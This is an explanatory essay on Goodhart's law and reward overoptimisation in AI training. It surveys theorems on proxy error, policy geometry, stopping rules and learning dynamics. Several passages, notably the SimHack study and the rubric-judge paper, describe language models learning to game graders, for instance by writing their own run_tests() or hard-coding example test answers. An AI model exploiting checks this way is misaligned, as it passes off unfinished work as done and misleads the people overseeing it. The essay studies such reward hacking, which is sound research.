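Gui and colleagues prove that when the proxy's error is normally distributed and its size varies with V, best-of-n converges on the level of V where the error is largest. If that level is below average, the result becomes worse than a random choice as n grows. One proxy that failed in their simulations had a rank accuracy of 83%. If the error is largest for the best outputs, heavy selection finds them.

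Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the damage begins for answers that are either correct or incorrect. Let the scores of each group be normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and later tends to zero. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

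n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, n* is about 3,000. Raising the larger standard deviation to 1.5 reduces n* to about 7.

Real reward models seldom fail this way under light selection. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top eighth of responses by score were correct at least as often as the average response. All six exceptions were in code generation. One model's selections improved up to two samples but had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three other models did worse than random choice from two samples onward.

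In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) interpret the tail theorems more pessimistically. They consider strong Goodhart the plausible default because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They also argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The first claim is a guess about which errors real proxies have, which the theorems don't establish. The second is well supported beyond the range a developer has tested, since success at 32 samples can't rule out a flaw as rare as the one-in-a-million gibberish output.

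### Optimisation moves towards unfamiliar inputs

Maxwell himself identified the main objection, which is that a learned proxy is likely to be noisier on inputs unlike its training data, so the highest scores may belong to unfamiliar inputs with large errors. The hopeful view assumes that errors are equally large on all inputs, but optimisation leads towards inputs where they are larger.

The effect can be large even if unfamiliar outputs are just as good as familiar ones. Suppose V is standard normal for all outputs, and W is normal with variance 1 for 99% of outputs and variance 4 for the unfamiliar 1%. At a score of 5, about a fifth of outputs are unfamiliar and expected V is 2.2. At a score of 7, nine-tenths are unfamiliar and expected V has dropped to 1.6. It returns to 2.2 only at a score of 11, which fewer than one output in 200 million reaches. Because this error is light-tailed and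 independent of V, the theorem still applies and expected V eventually rises without limit, but no realistic amount of sampling would reach the scores where it exceeds 2.2 again.

Good accuracy on held-out data doesn't answer the objection, because those data come from the old distribution. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment. A standard method fitted a predictive model, optimised the assignments against it and used model predictions to evaluate the result. The estimated employment gain was around 60%, although the true gain was zero. The optimisation therefore exploited the proxy without lowering V.

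Defenders of the hopeful view can reply that the logic of Wentworth's argument is still valid, because the objection only contradicts a premise. Wentworth assumed no useful knowledge about the error, and knowing that unfamiliar inputs have larger errors is useful knowledge. With the variances above, a familiar output that scores 4 has an expected V of 2, while an unfamiliar one that scores 5 has an expected V of 1. The developer should pick the familiar output despite its lower score, because the aim is to maximise expected V given everything known, and the raw proxy score is only part of what is known.

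*Embedded Agency* describes a way to bound the proxy's average error without estimating the error for every input, which is difficult. The developer specifies a distribution P of options on which the proxy is fairly reliable and a bound c on the average size of its error there. Sampling from the best-scoring tenth of P makes no option more than ten times as likely as it was under P, so the average size of the error is at most 10c. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee when P is the starting model's distribution, because it multiplies no output's probability by more than n and so limits the average error to nc. Gradient training has no such built-in limit, and it can turn an output that the starting model almost never produced into the usual one.

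## The view that limits on what can be reached turn improvement into loss

If the proxy's error is independent of the true objective V, even extreme selection leaves V no lower than it started. Cases in which optimisation lowers V therefore need another explanation, and Wentworth looked for one in trade-offs. The post *Constructing Goodhart* retells the story of Soviet nail factories, whose planners judged them by the number of nails and got huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The count is a good guide to how many machines to run, because machines affect the nails' value only through their number. It is a poor guide to the shape of the mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails but also makes each one smaller. Even so, if the current mould makes giant, useless nails, shrinking it at first improves both their number and their size.

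### A disc with a boundary

A commenter on the post suggested a two-variable version, which was refined in a reply. Let V = x + y and U = x, and suppose only points in the unit disc, x² + y² ≤ 1, are possible. Gradient ascent on U starts at (0, 0.8).

| Point | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8), the start | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8), where the path meets the boundary | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.8 |
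| (0.707, 0.707), the highest V | 0.707 | 1.414 | −0.707 |
| (1, 0), the highest U | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Inside the disc, the path runs straight to the right. The error W equals −y, which doesn't change, so U and V rise by the same amount. At the boundary, x can grow only if y shrinks, and the path follows the circle clockwise. At first x grows slightly more than y shrinks, so V rises from 1.4 to 1.414. After that, y shrinks more than x grows, and V falls to 1.

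The gradients of U and V are (1, 0) and (1, 1) everywhere, so the gradient cosine stays at 0.71 even while V falls. V falls here because the boundary blocks part of the step, whereas in the two-hills example it fell because the gradients turned. At the point (cos t, sin t), U rises by sin t for each unit moved along the circle, and V changes by sin t − cos t, so V falls once t is below 45 degrees.

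Slack makes x look like a good proxy. Over points spread evenly across the disc, U and V have a correlation of 0.71, because x can usually grow without any loss of y. The correlation is negative on the arc between the highest V and the highest U, but that arc is an eighth of the circle and has no area. Other parts of the boundary are harmless. For example, a run that starts at (0, −0.8) meets the circle at (0.6, −0.8) and slides up to (1, 0), with V rising all the way.

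The starting point also determines whether V ends higher or lower than it began. From (0, 0.8), V ends 0.2 higher. From (0.6, 0.8), it rises by 0.014 and then falls, ending 0.4 lower. Wentworth expects most real systems to begin at a point like the second, where no measure can improve without another getting worse, because people readily make improvements that require no such trade-off. That is a plausible guess about organisations, but the post offers no data for it.

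### Policies as points in a polytope

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) applies the same geometry to agents that make a series of decisions. The setting is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. In each state the agent picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of moving to each new state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

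The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it takes each action a in each state s, with later visits discounted:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(the agent is in s and takes a at time t)

Write r_U and r_V for the lists of proxy and true rewards, with one entry for each pair of state and action. The expected discounted rewards are then

U = η·r_U and V = η·r_V

As functions of the policy's action probabilities, U and V can be complicated. As functions of η they are linear.

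The possible values of η form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The faces exist because no occupancy can be negative, so a policy on a face never takes some action in some state. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. The other constraints are equations that balance the discounted visits to each state against the arrivals there. They reduce the polytope's dimension to |S|(|A| − 1), for |S| states and |A| actions.

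Some differences between reward lists, such as a constant added to every reward, don't affect which policy is better. Karwowski and colleagues therefore project both lists onto the directions in which η can vary and measure the angle θ between the projections. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere, θ is the same at every policy.

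### From the centre to a corner

One prompt with three possible outputs is enough to show the mechanism.

| Output | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Padded summary | 5 | 3 |
| Good summary | 4 | 5 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

The policies form a triangle, with a corner for each output. At the centre, all three outputs are equally likely, so the average proxy reward U is 3 and the average true reward V is 2.67. Subtracting these averages from each output's rewards gives a projected proxy of (2, 1, −3) and a projected true reward of (1/3, 7/3, −8/3), which are 34 degrees apart.

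Steepest ascent moves η in whichever available direction raises the proxy fastest per unit of distance. From the centre, it takes three units of probability from gibberish for every two it gives to the padded summary and one it gives to the good summary. Gibberish runs out when the padded summary has probability 5/9 and the good summary 4/9. By then V has risen to 3.89, because removing gibberish raises both objectives, and for V this gain outweighs the loss from favouring the padded summary over the good one. After that, the proxy can rise only by shifting probability from the good summary to the padded one, which lowers V to 3.

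To see when a face has this effect, let n be the direction pointing straight out of the polytope there. Let β be the angle between n and the projected proxy, and δ the angle between n and the projected true reward. The face blocks the part of the step along n. Along what is left, V changes at a rate proportional to

cos θ − cos β cos δ

In two dimensions this is negative exactly when n lies between the two reward directions. In the example, β is 11 degrees and δ is 23, which add up to the projected angle of 34. In any number of dimensions, V can't decrease on a face if θ is smaller than β, so a closer proxy is safe on more faces.

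With many states, the path meets one face after another and changes direction each time. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's slope along the path never increases. If a segment were steeper than the one before it, a straight line from the start of the earlier segment to the end of the later one would also be steeper than the earlier segment. Convexity keeps this line inside the polytope, so steepest ascent would have taken it instead. As the slope falls, the path turns further away from the projected proxy, so the true reward can more easily decrease along it.

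A language model never gives an output a probability of exactly zero, so its policy never reaches a face, but getting close is enough to turn improvement into loss. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar, 2024) studies a policy gradient method that moves η smoothly through the polytope's interior, measuring distance relative to the current occupancies. In the three-output example, such a flow multiplies each probability by an exponential of its score and rescales the total to 1. V rises to 3.59, when gibberish has a probability of about 2.6%, and then declines towards 3. The peak is lower and rounder than under steepest ascent, but the order of events is the same. Ordinary policy gradients in a network that shares parameters across states needn't follow either path, and Karwowski and colleagues expect them to resemble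 steepest ascent only roughly.

### How often the true reward drops

To estimate how common such declines are, Karwowski and colleagues generated four kinds of environment:

- square gridworlds with sides of 2 to 14 cells
- cliff walks, in which an agent next to the edge may slip and fall
- environments with 2 to 512 states and random transitions
- trees in which half the leaves end the episode and the other half lead back to the root

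For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random. They used one as the true reward and mixed the two to make ten proxies at increasing distances from it. They also varied the discount factor and the share of rewards set to zero.

For each proxy, the researchers computed policies at 27 levels of optimisation pressure instead of training by gradient ascent. They increased the pressure either by gradually reducing a bonus for randomness or by making higher-valued actions increasingly likely. The true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points.

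The drops were mostly small. In follow-up experiments in random environments, they averaged around 0.03 or less, counting runs with no drop, on a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. Drops were larger and began earlier when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was wider, as expected from the geometry. But the correlation between this angle and the size of the drop was only 0.29, so most of the variation must depend on other things, such as which faces the path meets. The number of states made no significant difference. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards had slightly larger drops.

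### When to stop

A developer who can bound the projected angle can stop before any decline. Let α be the angle between the current step and the projected proxy. The true reward lies within θ of the proxy, so its angle to the step is at most α + θ. While this sum is below 90 degrees, V must rise. Once it is above 90, some reward within the bound would fall, namely the one that leans directly away from the step. Since α + θ > 90° is the same as cos α < sin θ, the rule is to stop at the first policy i for which

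(Uᵢ₊₁ − Uᵢ) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ ‖M r_U‖

where M r_U is the projected proxy. The left-hand side is the proxy's slope along the next step, and ‖M r_U‖ is the steepest slope possible. The rule needs no measurement of V, only the bound θ.

The paper's pseudocode has this inequality backwards. It continues while the slope is at or below the threshold, so a run from the interior would end before its first step, when the slope is at its maximum.

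In the three-output example, the slope along the last edge is 0.19 of the maximum, which is below the threshold of sin 34°, or 0.56. The rule therefore stops at the edge, with V at its peak of 3.89. But suppose the true values were 5 for the padded summary, 2 for the good one and 0 for gibberish. The labels would then be wrong, but the developer can't see that. The angle would be 26° and the threshold 0.43, so the rule would stop at the same policy, with V at 3.67, although continuing would have raised V to 5. The proxy's scores and path are identical in the two cases, so no rule based on them alone can do well in both.

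Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the same environments, giving it the correct angle. It prevented every drop, at a considerable cost in true reward:

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff walks | 44% | 43% |
| Gridworlds with a rewarded path | 41% | 37% |
| Gridworlds with rewards at the end | 30% | 21% |
| Trees | 21% | 9% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

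The averages include the runs in which stopping helped, so on balance the rule lost more than it gained in every kind of environment. Losses were smaller when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule only where avoiding a decline matters more than average performance.

### A conflicting pair of policies almost always exists

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for a stronger guarantee that holds whatever path the optimiser takes. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. Their result applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, which means roughly that every small adjustment to some policy stays in the set. They prove that two rewards are unhackable on such a set only if one reward gives every policy the same value or both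 rank all the policies identically.

The polytope shows why. Let a and b be the projected proxy and true reward, each scaled to length 1. From any interior policy, a small step in the direction a − b changes U in proportion to 1 − cos θ and V in proportion to cos θ − 1, so U rises and V falls unless θ is zero. The same is true among nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets also contain open regions.

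A proxy that differs from the true objective can more easily avoid reversing its rankings when the set of policies is finite. Suppose a robot can clean three rooms that matter equally, but the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom. If each plan fixes which rooms the robot cleans, the proxy and the true objective never rank two plans in strictly opposite order. They can do so if the robot may act randomly. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1, while cleaning only the attic nine times in ten, and nothing otherwise, has a value of 0.9 on both.

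Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy on a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original statement omits, that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. It also derives the impossibility result for open regions using only gradients. If the gradients of two non-constant objectives point in the same direction wherever neither is zero, the objectives rank all policies identically. Otherwise, some small step raises one objective and lowers the other. This version also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

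These theorems show that a harmful change exists, but not that training would make it. In the interior of the polytope, steepest ascent moves along a, and V rises whenever θ is below 90 degrees. The cleaning proxy is hackable once randomness is allowed, yet a robot that maximises it cleans two of the three rooms. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it counts policies with high true reward and low proxy reward, which optimisation is unlikely to find. Training can make a harmful change at a boundary, which can force the optimiser out of the direction a and into one that lowers V. Both the theorems and the boundary argument assume finitely many states and actions.

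### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, predict outcomes by assuming more about the trade-off. In their model, true utility depends on several attributes, and the proxy depends on only some of them. Both increase with every attribute they include. Increasing any attribute uses more of a limited resource, each attribute has a minimum, and the optimiser eventually raises the proxy as high as possible.

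If the process settles at some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise the optimiser could lower one a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero and the proxy is revenue plus engagement. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which gives a true utility of 14.1. Setting all four to 5 would give 20. A system that starts with 3, 3, 6 and 6 has a true utility of 18, so optimising the proxy lowers it by almost 4.

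The loss can also be unlimited. Take V = x + y and U = x again, with the constraint eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. The best point is (0, 0), where V is 0. As y falls, the proxy approaches but never reaches log 2, about 0.69. At y = −10, x is within 0.00003 of the limit and V is −9.3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully optimising any incomplete proxy must take utility below any chosen level if and only if the states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach a given utility always form a closed and bounded set. This condition typically holds because of diminishing returns or rising costs. In the disc, the omitted attribute can't usefully fall far, because pushing y below zero frees no room for x.

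One remedy in their model is to make the optimiser leave the omitted attributes unchanged. If the proxy values the other attributes correctly, raising it then also raises the true value. In the disc, holding y at 0.8 ends the run at (0.6, 0.8), where V is 99% of its maximum. This is hard to do in practice because it means protecting attributes that nobody has listed.

Some limits are therefore useful. In the disc, an optimiser too weak to push x past 0.707 would stop at the best possible point. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more general argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They give conditions under which a highly capable agent with a fixed, imperfect objective produces catastrophic outcomes, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under these conditions, constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. They also note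 that most reward hacking in earlier literature was benign.

### How far the geometry carries over

The 19.3% figure depends on how Karwowski and colleagues sampled the rewards. Two random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the proxies ranged from near copies of the true reward to almost unrelated functions. Developers don't choose proxies that way, so the share of real training runs with a decline could be much lower or higher.

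Designed proxies have systematic errors, and even a small one can keep an agent from pursuing the true goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a decision process with a terminal goal that gives a large reward M and an instrumental goal that helps the agent get there. The proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of M/20 at the instrumental goal. Reaching the terminal goal commits the agent to a very long stay in an ordinary state, so the agent gets the highest average proxy reward by staying at the instrumental goal forever.

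The result may also not hold at larger scale, because the environments had at most a few hundred states and the experiment computed policies directly, without training a network. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found losses in more realistic settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. After reinforcement learning on the proxy, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the base policy's.

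The results of Laidlaw and colleagues show that losses also occur outside toy problems, but they don't identify boundaries as the cause. The researchers allow the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong in states that the base policy rarely visits, so the agents may have moved to states where the error was large. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was total commuting time. Either a trade-off between the two or a breakdown of their relationship in unfamiliar conditions would produce the same loss on the true objective.

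The bound on the angle is the weakest part of the stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements or from the accuracy of the learned reward, and warn that if the bound is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, face the same problem with a related method, which trains against the worst true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy on a reference policy's behaviour. Their penalty has the factor √(1 − r²)/r, which is tan θ if r is the cosine of θ. Karwowski and colleagues derive the same factor for the worst case within an angle. Liu, Sun and Zheng know of no principled way to choose r, so they searched over several values and chose ones between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the task.

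Optimising a proxy can fail completely even when the projected angle between the proxy and the true objective is tiny. Suppose a prompt has a million possible outputs whose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact except for one piece of gibberish, which has a true value of 0 and a proxy score of 10. The projected angle is about 0.6 degrees, because a single error hardly changes a list of a million entries. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the best of the other outputs scores around 5, so fully optimising the proxy always produces the gibberish. To stop in time, the developer would have to know that the angle was 0.6 degrees and not zero, but a sample of a few thousand outputs would almost never include the gibberish. The developer also could not tell from the angle whether training would ever find that output.

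## The view that the learning process decides which errors matter

Whether training reaches a proxy's worst error depends partly on which outputs the model produces at the start and how the update rule treats them. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found that, for a simple kind of policy, some errors are harmless and others make the true objective rise faster than training on it directly would.

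### How an output gains probability

The analysis covers one prompt with finitely many outputs. Each output y has a fixed list of numbers φ(y), its features. The parameters θ give it a logit, φ(y)·θ, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(φ(y)·θ) / Σ exp(φ(z)·θ), summing over all outputs z

Let r_U(y) be the proxy score of a single output. The output's advantage is the amount by which this score exceeds the average U:

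A(y) = r_U(y) − U

For this policy, the gradient of log π(y) is φ(y) minus the average feature list. Putting that into the policy gradient identity and collecting terms gives

∇U = Σ π(z) A(z) φ(z)

Shang and colleagues study gradient flow, the limit of gradient ascent with very small steps, in which θ moves at the rate ∇U. The logit of y then changes at the rate φ(y)·∇U, which is

π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) A(z) φ(z)·φ(y), summing over the other outputs z

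The first term is the output's own contribution, which is positive if the output scores above average and is proportional to how often the policy produces it. The sum is the contribution of the other outputs. If two summaries have similar features, rewarding one also raises the logit of the other. When no two outputs share features and every feature list has length 1, only π(y)A(y) is left.

### Errors that make no difference

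Under gradient flow the average proxy reward U never falls. An output that scores below the starting average therefore stays below average throughout training, so its own contribution to its logit is always negative. Suppose the starting average is 3 and the reward model gives 2 to a summary that deserves 0. The summary still loses probability, though a little more slowly than it should. Shang and colleagues call such an error benign. The exceptions are when the low-scoring output is the best one available, or when it shares features with high-scoring outputs that raise its logit.

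An error on an improbable output is also benign, because the output's contribution to the gradient contains the factor π(y). The usual explanation is that the algorithm rarely samples the output, so it rarely receives the wrong score. Shang and colleagues prove the stronger result that the error's effect remains negligible even with exact gradients, where every output contributes to every step. Because of the same factor, a proxy that is wrong only among outputs much better than the model's usual ones does little harm, at least early in training.

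### A wrong score that speeds up training

The π(y) factor also has a cost. A likely output with a fairly good score can gain probability faster than a rare one with the best score. Take three outputs that share no features:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Bad | 0.45 | −1 | −1 |

When training uses the true reward, the average reward starts at 0, and the logits of the best, mediocre and worst outputs change at rates of 0.05, 0.40 and −0.45. The mediocre output's logit rises eight times as fast as the best one's because the mediocre output is ten times as likely. The proxy is wrong only about the mediocre output. When training uses the proxy, the average starts at −0.9, the rates are 0.095, −0.05 and −0.045, and only the best output's logit rises.

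| Training time | V when training on the true reward | V when training on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Training on the true reward moves more than 98% of the probability to the mediocre output, while the best output falls from 5% to about 1%. By then almost all the policy's outputs have the same score, so advantages are close to zero and the gradient is tiny. V reaches 0.9 only at about t = 540, compared with t = 13 when training on the proxy.

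At the start of training, the gradients of the proxy and the true reward have a cosine of 0.07, and V rises 73 times as fast on the true reward as on the proxy. A developer who compared the two by these gradients would choose the true reward, even though training on it is slower overall.

Shang and colleagues prove a general version for outputs that share no features. If the best output starts with probability p, bringing V close to its maximum takes a time of at least order p^(−14/13) on the true reward, and at most order 1/p on a proxy that gives the mediocre output the lowest score. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows without limit as p shrinks, but very slowly. Making p a million times smaller raises it less than threefold, so the proof guarantees only a modest speed-up in realistic cases. The simulations are more persuasive. With five outputs and starting probabilities like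 those above, training on the true reward stalled in the same way, with both exact and sampled gradients.

### How the same mechanism does harm

The familiar harmful error is a bad output that outscores the best one, but a proxy can also do harm when it ranks the best output first. If the two reward columns in the example are swapped, the middle output has a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 0.8. Training on the proxy then stalls on this bad output. V falls from −0.9 to about −0.98 while the proxy reward climbs from 0 to 0.8, and V rises towards 1 only after hundreds of units of time. This overoptimisation would eventually correct itself, but anyone who stopped training on the plateau would conclude that the proxy had failed permanently.

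Shared features can turn a beneficial error into a harmful one. If the best and mediocre outputs have very similar features, a low score for the mediocre output pulls the best one down too. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy may then never come close to the best output, even though training on the true reward would have reached it. If the two feature lists point in opposing directions, the stall on the true reward lasts longer than in the example and can be permanent.

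The classification is of limited use to a developer. Good and mediocre answers to the same question usually have a lot in common, and nobody can tell from a proxy's scores how a network will generalise from one to the other. The theory also assumes fixed features, but training a real network changes them.

### How rare an exploit has to be

The claim that improbable errors are benign comes with a time limit. Let Z be the set of outputs on which the proxy is wrong, Δ the largest error among them, and B the length of the longest feature list. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy and training on the true reward give policies within ε of each other up to time T if

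π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T))

The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of outputs. The proof first bounds how fast the outputs in Z can gain probability. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, no logit can change faster than 2B² per unit of time, so π(Z) grows by at most a factor of exp(4B²T). While π(Z) stays small, the two gradients stay close, and so do the policies.

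With B = 1, T = 1, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the exploit's starting probability can be at most about 4.5 in a million. At T = 2, the limit falls to about 2 in ten billion. In the three-output example, training on the true reward for T = 1 raises V from 0 to only 0.31, so a guarantee covering a useful amount of training would require the exploit to be implausibly rare at the start.

The bound is very conservative in simple cases. If there are only two outputs, with no shared features, and the exploit scores 1 while the ordinary output scores 0, the exploit's probability p grows at the rate 2p²(1 − p)². If p starts at 4.5 in a million, it reaches one half at about t = 110,000. With shared features, likely, high-scoring outputs that resemble the exploit raise its logit at a rate that doesn't depend on how rare it is, so its probability can grow exponentially for as long as those outputs keep gaining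 probability. In both cases, a rare exploit can be relied on to stay rare only for a limited amount of training.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, provide evidence from 325 training runs in which small language models learned to solve programming problems. Each run had a deliberate loophole. In one environment, the prompt named the function the grader would call, run_tests(), but didn't show it, so a model could write its own version and pass. In the other, the prompt included some example tests, and a model could hard-code their answers. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled solutions exploited the loophole.

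The starting rate of hacking did not determine when hacking became frequent. Some models that rarely hacked at first soon used the exploit often, while others with a higher starting rate took much longer. Repeated runs with identical settings also differed. In the environment with visible tests, ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at the start and blatant hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually became dominant.

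Other results fit the logit equation. Drawing more solutions per problem made exploitation begin earlier, as expected if a rare exploit has to appear in a sample before training can reinforce it. Training on easy problems first also tended to make it begin earlier. A solution that exploited the loophole earned the same reward as a correct one, so in the equation the more likely of the two gains faster. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct solutions to the hard problems at the end are rare and so compete little with the exploit.

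Deng and colleagues also fitted a simulator, SimHack, to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. In the simulator, a hack on one problem can change the probability of hacking on all the others. They used it to predict the median onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training set-ups. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. They then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems, which delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. The proxy and its loophole stayed the same, so the delay came entirely from the learning process.

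The kind of error also affects when a model learns to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training against judges with known biases. Models learned early to exploit biases towards a certain tone or vocabulary, and learned later to exploit a bias towards self-praise. The paper links these differences in timing to how entangled each bias is with the task.

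### Scoring reward models by the harm they do

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better output higher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already proved, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly if its scores for that policy's outputs have low variance. In the formula for ∇U, the gradient is an average of features weighted by advantages, so its length is at most B times the standard deviation of the scores. A reward model that ranks every output correctly but gives them all nearly the same score therefore produces almost no gradient. The variance depends on what the policy produces, so a reward model can suit one language model and not another.

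Starting variance doesn't explain the three-output example. The true reward is the slower objective, yet its starting variance is 0.82, compared with 0.19 for the proxy. It loses that variance later, when the policy settles on the mediocre output.

Shang and colleagues used their classification to adjust ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware version forgives a wrong ranking if every rejected output scores below the average score of the starting model's own outputs, because such outputs shouldn't gain probability. To test it, they trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and measured the gain in gold reward. The rank correlations below follow from their published averages:

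| Language model | Correlation of gain with ranking accuracy | Correlation of gain with harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The harm-aware version never does worse here, but it does substantially better for only two models. With 13 reward models, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.3 in either direction, so this is weak support. For Qwen the two measures almost coincide, presumably because an untuned base model's average score is so low that rejected outputs rarely fall below it. The theory of improbable errors implies that likely outputs should get more weight, but giving them more weight did not consistently help. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on a standard benchmark instead of the training prompts, the correlations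 were negative.

Ranking accuracy and harm-aware accuracy both failed to single out one small reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, that worked badly for some models. Its ranking accuracy was 82.8%, in the middle of the 13 reward models. It produced the largest gain of the 13 for OLMo but lowered the gold reward for Qwen and the smaller Llama model. After training on it, the smaller Llama won only 0.9% of comparisons with the version from before this training, according to a GPT judge, while the other 12 reward models gave win rates of about 70% or more. Yet the reward model's harm-aware accuracy for that Llama was 85.0%, the same as that of a reward model that worked well.

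### Partial credit

When a task can be checked automatically, a developer can choose to reward partly correct answers or only complete ones. If only complete answers have true value, partial credit is the kind of proxy error that can cause a stall. Shang and colleagues tested this by adding two formatting rules to ordinary prompts. One scheme gave 0.5 for each rule a response followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

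In one experiment, a response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Without training, models follow the first rule far more often than the second. Qwen3-1.7B learned only the easier rule when the reward gave partial credit, but an all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. Both rewards worked for a pair of rules that the model followed about equally often at the start.

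However, all-or-nothing rewards were unreliable in this setting, teaching both rules in roughly half of the runs and neither rule in the rest. The model can't start learning from them until a complete answer appears among its samples. If one response in a thousand is complete, the 96 samples drawn for each prompt include a complete one only about 9% of the time. For some other pairs of rules with unequal starting rates, partial credit taught both rules and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing rewards helped when complete answers were almost absent at the start.

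### Exploits that the model never tries

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues more generally that the learning process matters more than the reward function's maximum. In policy gradient training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the presses strengthen the robot's habits of recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot might earn far more reward by pressing the button itself, but if it never does so, training never reinforces that action.

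Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these guarantees rest on conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as trying every action, which would quickly destroy a real robot. Turner also argues that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies it. If the robot gets reward only when rubbish ends up in the bin, a robot that cares about tidiness and one that cares about the button do equally well.

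The claim about untried actions holds exactly for policy gradients estimated from samples. However, reinforcing similar outputs can raise an untried output's probability until the policy produces it.

Critics replied that a capable model can work out what earns reward. Real graders make mistakes, so reward doesn't always match task completion, even in ordinary training without unusual exploration. In those cases, a model that reasons about what the grader will accept outscores one that just attempts the task, and gradient descent reinforces the higher-scoring behaviour. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a later forum question, records a further objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner limits the 2022 argument to policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, and notes that it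 doesn't cover training that starts from a pretrained language model.

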